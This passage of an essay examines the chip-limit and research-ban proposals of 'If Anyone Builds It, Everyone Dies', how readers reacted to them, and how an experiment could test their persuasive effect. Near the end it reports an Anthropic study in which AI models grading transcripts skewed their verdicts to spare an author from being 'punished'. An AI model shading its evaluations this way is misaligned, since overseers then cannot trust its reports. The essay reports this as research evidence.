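If better algorithms would defeat any limit on chips, the plan works only if governments can define which research to stop. In the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the main category of restricted research is any improvement to "the methods used to create frontier models" that makes them more capable or efficient. It covers model design, training procedures, and the selection and creation of data, but not methods that leave the trained model unchanged, such as better prompts.

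The ban covers data but not prompts, and both choices cause problems. If Ho is right that better data drives much of the progress, the ban has to cover data to be worthwhile. But collecting good mathematics problems or removing errors from medical records is ordinary work in many fields, and the same files could help someone train a better general model. Leaving out prompts protects millions of ordinary users, but it also permits some ways of getting more from an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that spending more computing power after training can further improve a model's abilities.

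The drafters saw some of these difficulties. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI may be so broad that it covers harmless programs such as spellcheckers. A ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards a different kind of AI that needed fewer chips. The website's drafters note that AlphaGo, the machine learning program that mastered the board game Go in 2016, doesn't fit neatly into the stages in which developers now build models.

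A research ban would also have to prevent rare breakthroughs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, from an older design to the transformer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer contributed about two years of normal progress, and they worry that another such idea could arrive with little warning. Officials might stop nearly all the research on their list and still miss the most important result. The limits on training would give the research ban some support, however, if a new design's value did not show in small experiments.

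The draft treaty would be enforced against people as well as projects. Governments would stop anyone from teaching or publishing banned research. The agency could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in some organisations. In a note, the drafters suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. With penalties that severe, the treaty would need to define what it bans much more clearly.

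American law offers an uncertain precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated the right to free speech.

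A reader who welcomed the November 2025 report described its approach as a committee that decides what counts as research towards human-level AI and then bans it. The reader wanted a category that politicians could accept and that would still catch most of the dangerous work. To start a discussion, the reader offered some ideas they admitted were bad, such as requiring researchers to name a specific task, like predicting how proteins interact, or banning any system that worked well when copied into another field. The reader also feared that a committee under heavy pressure to relax the rules could draw a useless boundary and pretend it was a good one. One of the report's drafters replied that the team had no good answers about the details and might spend a couple of months on them as its next big project.

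## Whether the chip plan helped or hurt the book's case

Readers of the book meet the warning first and the remedy near the end, and the remedy could change what they think of the warning. There are at least four ways this might happen:

- The plan would cost AI companies a lot of money, so readers may take it as a sign that Yudkowsky and Soares are sincere.
- An eight-chip limit and a research ban may make weaker rules look moderate.
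- Readers who find the plan absurd or frightening may decide that the argument leading to it must be wrong.
- The plan is short, so the ending may feel weak after such an alarming build-up.

Most of the evidence comes from people who wrote about their reactions online, often on forums where people already discussed AI risk regularly. Their accounts can show that the chip plan affected how some readers saw the book's case, but not how common this was.

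### A proposal that threatens profits

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is the clearest case of the remedy making the book's warning more persuasive. The reviewer, who has a background in national security, suspected before reading the book that talk of extinction served AI executives by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from present harms. Such talk also seemed to lead only to more AI research, never to anything that would hurt the companies financially. After reading it, the reviewer thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were entirely sincere and were proposing something that threatened the companies' profits, which made them "much more convincing".

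The credit probably belongs to the halt rather than the eight-chip limit, since a treaty that stopped frontier training but ignored small owners would threaten profits just as much. Sincerity was also not enough to convince the reader, who became more worried about extinction but found the treaty section "rather underwhelming". They were, however, persuaded that nobody knows where the threshold for superintelligence lies, which is the book's reason for setting the chip limit low.

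An employee of a leading AI company replied that there were other signs of sincerity, since people often quit well-paid jobs at these companies to speak about the danger, and the companies most willing to take costly precautions also talk about it most. More such signs appeared a year later. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Politicians to Humanity* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Altman also said that safety concerns were a factor in delaying OpenAI's stock market listing. Readers now have less need of a chip plan to show them that people in the field are serious.

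### Whether an extreme demand helps moderate ones

Scott Alexander discussed the choice of tactics in his review, published a few days before the book went on sale. While giving out grants for AI safety the year before, he had asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of more prestigious groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity".

Alexander describes most people in the field, including himself, as uncertain and looking for the least bad incremental solutions. They might put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30 percent. For now, they want to keep AI companies honest, help the responsible ones stay in the race and learn how AI goals work, then decide on stronger measures when the danger is closer and easier to understand. He estimates that MIRI puts the chance of extinction at around 95 to 99 percent, and it sees the incremental approach as a hard hat against an asteroid.

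According to Alexander, both sides say what they believe, but each also thinks its own message is better public relations. The incrementalists think moderation preserves their access to universities, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and might turn against AI if someone made the case plainly.

Collier names Alexander among the bloggers who recommend the book to general readers despite doubts about its main premise. Alexander's later defence of Plan A shows that he shares MIRI's interest in hardware but not its demand for a halt. It doesn't settle which message works better on the public.

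Mowshowitz defends the book's tactics without endorsing its demand. He argues that many successful movements began with demands outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as respectable. His examples are the abolition of slavery and, among harmful causes, the imposition of communism and fascism. But these movements all succeeded, and a fair test would also count those that made extreme demands and failed.

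Mowshowitz first thought the eight-chip limit was insane, then moved to "talking price". His shift is the closest thing to an example of the plan making a smaller demand look reasonable. But he had been writing about AI every week for years, and most readers would be less patient with an idea that first struck them as insane.

MacAskill tells a story that suggests the opposite. In 2024 he tried to persuade a potential donor to start funding AI safety. The donor took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on the field. MacAskill failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. He guesses that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time was a big factor. His guess is about the article, not the book, but if he is right, the extreme demand made the moderate ones look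 worse because the donor couldn't tell them apart.

Mowshowitz answers this kind of worry by saying that opponents will always try to discredit a movement by pointing to its most extreme members, or will invent some if they have to. That is a reasonable reply about opponents, but it doesn't address MacAskill's potential donor, who already accepted the danger.

A third reaction came from a blogger who writes as cipher, for whom the book made a milder rule look inadequate instead of moderate. In September 2025, soon after the book came out, California's governor signed an AI safety law. The blogger imagined that Yudkowsky and Soares would see it as "a mere bandaid on a gushing wound", and after reading the book agreed. That reaction could still help a milder rule if such readers voted for it as a first step, but they could also lose interest in it.

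### When the remedy casts doubt on the warning

One hostile reviewer called the book's policy prescriptions "basically nonsense". After listing the eight-GPU limit and the bombing of unregistered data centres, the reviewer asked how anyone had got to this point and blamed Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should outweigh everything else. The reviewer treated the policies as a symptom of bad reasoning. The plan may have turned the reviewer against the book's warning, but someone who already rejected the warning would write the same passage.

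A Spanish reader with no technical background gave a fuller account in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*. They thought the proposals were consistent with the book's beliefs but made without serious attention to feasibility, enforcement or governments' differing interests. They called the policies so disconnected from what is doable "as to be self-defeating", and listed this among the main reasons they were unpersuaded. Their other main reasons were the book's quasi-religious style, its authors' lack of experience in building AI models, and disagreement among experts.

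The policies may have reduced the Spanish reader's confidence in the book, but the reader still took the danger more seriously after reading it than before. They put the risk at about one in five, called that absurdly high, said they would support strong countermeasures, and planned to recommend the book.

Several others, such as Shlegeris and Nomads Vagabonds, valued the book's first two parts and rejected the last. Both already knew the arguments about AI risk, which probably made it easier to reject one part and accept the rest. A newcomer may be more likely to judge the book as a whole. A sceptic who commented on Alexander's review argued both that computers only follow their software and that rival powers wouldn't keep to a treaty. Another commenter pointed out that whether a goal is desirable and whether it is possible are separate questions.

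Someone tried to get around this problem with an informal experiment on Yudkowsky's Time article. After a debate about whether the article would put people off, they sent it to four friends who didn't work on AI and weren't part of the effective altruism movement. The first friend found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone. The article would have faced this objection to its premise even if it hadn't mentioned air strikes. The experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the proposed policy, because it had only four readers and none of them was given a version without the policy.

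MacAskill is concerned about what readers will remember. He gave an AI model, GPT-5 Pro, the text of the book and had it write a summary, then guess what readers would think the book was about. The summary mentions consolidating and monitoring computing power under a treaty. The guess leaves out chip monitoring and describes a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto in which governments must ban frontier AI and be ready to sabotage or bomb rogue data centres.

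A model's guess is weak evidence about human memory, and MacAskill used it only to explain his objection. But it fits the press coverage, which mentioned military strikes more often than controls on chips. During the argument over the Time article, one participant had also warned that people would hear a call to bomb data centres unilaterally rather than a call for a coalition to enforce a treaty. If the remedy puts readers off, much of the harm to the book's case may come from the talk of air strikes. The chip limit might even have helped if more people had noticed it, because inspectors in a declared building are less alarming than bombs.

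### An ending with too little in it

The complaint that the plan is too thin has more support. The reader with a national security background later wrote that, with a more realistic political analysis, the book "might just be called 'Everyone's Going to Die.'" The reviewer who noted how late the policy appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave the book four stars. However, the policy begins in Chapter 13, and this reviewer found the online material for that chapter more direct than the printed text.

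Another reader accepted the thesis but couldn't see how anyone would solve alignment without running experiments on advanced chips. This reader wanted to know how people could cautiously use monitored chips, if they were allowed, to gain control of AI, and wished the book had offered "a ray of hope". The draft treaty on the website partly addresses this by permitting existing models and small training runs, but it gives much less detail on how alignment would be solved. The reader didn't object to the plan as a way to stop the danger from growing, but couldn't see what would come next.

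The Spanish reader took the brevity as a sign of despair. They felt Yudkowsky and Soares were almost admitting humanity was doomed and proposing measures they knew nobody would adopt. Yudkowsky had in fact said of his Time article that he didn't expect governments to adopt its policy. But in a footnote, the reader wondered whether this was too cynical, since people had dealt with ozone depletion and other serious dangers once the public saw them clearly.

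In the discussion that followed, a programmer who had closely followed the work on the Y2K bug said that companies could have seen the problem coming decades earlier but did most of the work in 1999. The Spanish reader thought people act when they understand a risk's size, are fairly certain of it, and know what to do about it, and that AI risk falls short on all three. If so, a more practical account of the chip plan might have strengthened the book's warning as well as its policy proposal, because people can more easily take a danger seriously when they can do something about it.

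A longer plan would also have given critics more to attack. The Spanish reader wanted more about enforcement, and the website's answer includes auditors placed in research organisations and interviews with scientists. Those details would reassure some readers but frighten others more than a short passage about eight chips would.

### What readers say changed their minds

The most detailed account of a reviewer being won over by the book doesn't mention chips. The blogger cipher called the book's arguments simplistic in a first review, written after 49 pages. After finishing the book, cipher agreed that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence because nobody knows how to align it.

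The blogger still thought the book's language about what AIs "want" was manipulative, and joked about the size of the plot holes in the extinction story. But the story made the general danger easier for them to accept, as did the book's account of the Chernobyl disaster, in which several unlikely conditions combined and the reaction escalated faster than people could respond. A passage on leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer persuaded the blogger that uncertainty was no excuse for complacency, and that they had been complacent themselves. They ended by describing the book as an inspiring call to action.

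This suggests the warning can persuade a sceptical reader without much help from the chip plan. The plan may still have had some effect, because the blogger read the policy chapters before writing the second review, and people often don't know what changed their minds.

Another critic, writing in the newsletter Changing Lanes, had argued that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things, but reconsidered because of evidence from outside the book. When republishing the review, the critic added a note about a recent Anthropic report in which researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive verdicts about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author "punished", and 3 percent of the time when told that a positive verdict would. The critic took this as a sign that AIs might be starting to want things after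 all. The objection was about whether the danger existed, so no change to the chip plan could have answered it.

Many complaints about the book are also unrelated to its policies. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a reader who had expected a detailed explanation of how modern AI works and didn't get one. In Transformer, Hashim called the book a chore to read. The title alone puts some people off before they reach the eight-chip limit. Jeremy Williams, who writes the sustainability blog The Earthbound Report, began his November 2026 review by saying that the book hadn't been on his reading list and that its title was hyperbolic.

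### What sales, polls and politics can't show

Sales figures and bestseller lists can't show whether the chip plan helped, because people buy a book before they read its last chapters. They may have bought this one because of its title, its endorsements, or an advertising campaign with the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating". There is also no edition without the chip plan to compare sales or reviews with.

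Polls on regulation have a similar problem. Someone who tells a pollster that governments should regulate AI may be thinking of jobs, fraud or children's safety. Even support for a ban on superintelligence doesn't imply support for monitoring chips, as the book's admirers show. A poll about the plan itself would have to describe it, and the answers would depend heavily on the wording. If pollsters said only that people could not own more than eight GPUs, many respondents would picture gaming computers. If pollsters also explained how expensive the chips are and that owners could keep more by accepting inspections, the answers might be different.

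Public opinion and politics also respond to events. When lawmakers demanded action from Congress in September 2026, International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) described the latest catalyst as the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence without properly addressing the risks. The book may have prepared some people to listen to Coxon, but a rise in concern a year after publication is poor evidence of the book's influence, and even weaker evidence that the chip plan, one proposal near its end, made a difference.

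The clearest political sign would be a government proposing to gather and inspect chips. The steps under discussion in late 2026 were much smaller. Yildirim reported that when Amodei called for a slower pace, the politicians with the power to act said not yet. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, published that November, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote that Presidents Trump and Xi might use a summit in Shenzhen to discuss a communication channel for AI incidents. The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which came out of a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such a channel resembles the secure lines between officials that MIRI suggests as an early step towards its agreement. But governments have wanted such lines for decades for their own reasons, and this one would not require anyone to declare their chips.

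### An experiment that could answer the question

A researcher could find out by giving different versions of the book's argument to people chosen at random. Because chance decides who reads which version, the groups should be similar at the start, and any large difference afterwards would probably come from the text. Five versions would separate most of the effects:

- **Warning only:** the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, followed by unrelated text to keep the length the same.
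- **Treaty:** the warning and a call for an international ban, with no mention of chips or force.
- **Chips:** the treaty version plus chip consolidation and the eight-chip limit.
- **Chips and strikes:** the chips version plus the threat to destroy rogue data centres.
- **Detailed chips:** the chips version with the website's explanations of costs, inspections and permitted uses.

Afterwards, everyone would estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction and rate the authors' sincerity. They would then answer separate questions about whether they supported company safety reports, a chip register, a treaty, and the eight-chip limit. Belief and policy need separate questions because a reader may accept the danger but oppose the plan, or support chip controls for reasons unrelated to extinction.

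| Possible effect | Versions to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan shows sincerity | Chips and treaty | The chips group rates the authors as more sincere and believes the warning more |
| The plan makes milder rules look moderate | Chips and treaty | The chips group gives more support to safety reports or a chip register |
| The plan discredits the warning | Chips and treaty | The chips group gives a lower chance of extinction |
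| Air strikes do the damage | Chips and strikes, and chips | Belief falls only when the text mentions strikes |
| The plan is too brief | Detailed chips, and chips | The detailed version increases belief or support |

For most of these questions, it is better to compare the chips version with the treaty version than with the warning alone. Any call for a worldwide ban might make the authors look sincere or unrealistic, so the difference between the treaty and chips versions would show what the hardware proposal adds.

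The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose that half of the treaty group considers extinction a serious danger, and the researcher wants to detect a change of 5 percentage points in the chips group. With the usual standards, a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

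Five groups would therefore need about 7,800 people, though an effect of 10 points would take only a quarter as many. Four friends or a dozen blog posts are too few to detect a difference this small.

The result would apply only to people who read the plan. If the plan lowered belief by 5 points among them but only 40 percent of buyers read it, the average effect on buyers would be 2 points. The researcher could also contact everyone again after a month and ask them to describe the book's proposals in their own words. Counting how many people remembered bombs and how many remembered inspectors would test MacAskill's guess directly.

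Many people will know the plan only secondhand. Mowshowitz relays another supporter's reminder that most conversations about the book will be with people who haven't read it. The researcher could give some participants a newspaper review instead of the book's text, and compare responses to reviews that mention only the air strikes with responses to reviews that also explain the monitoring.
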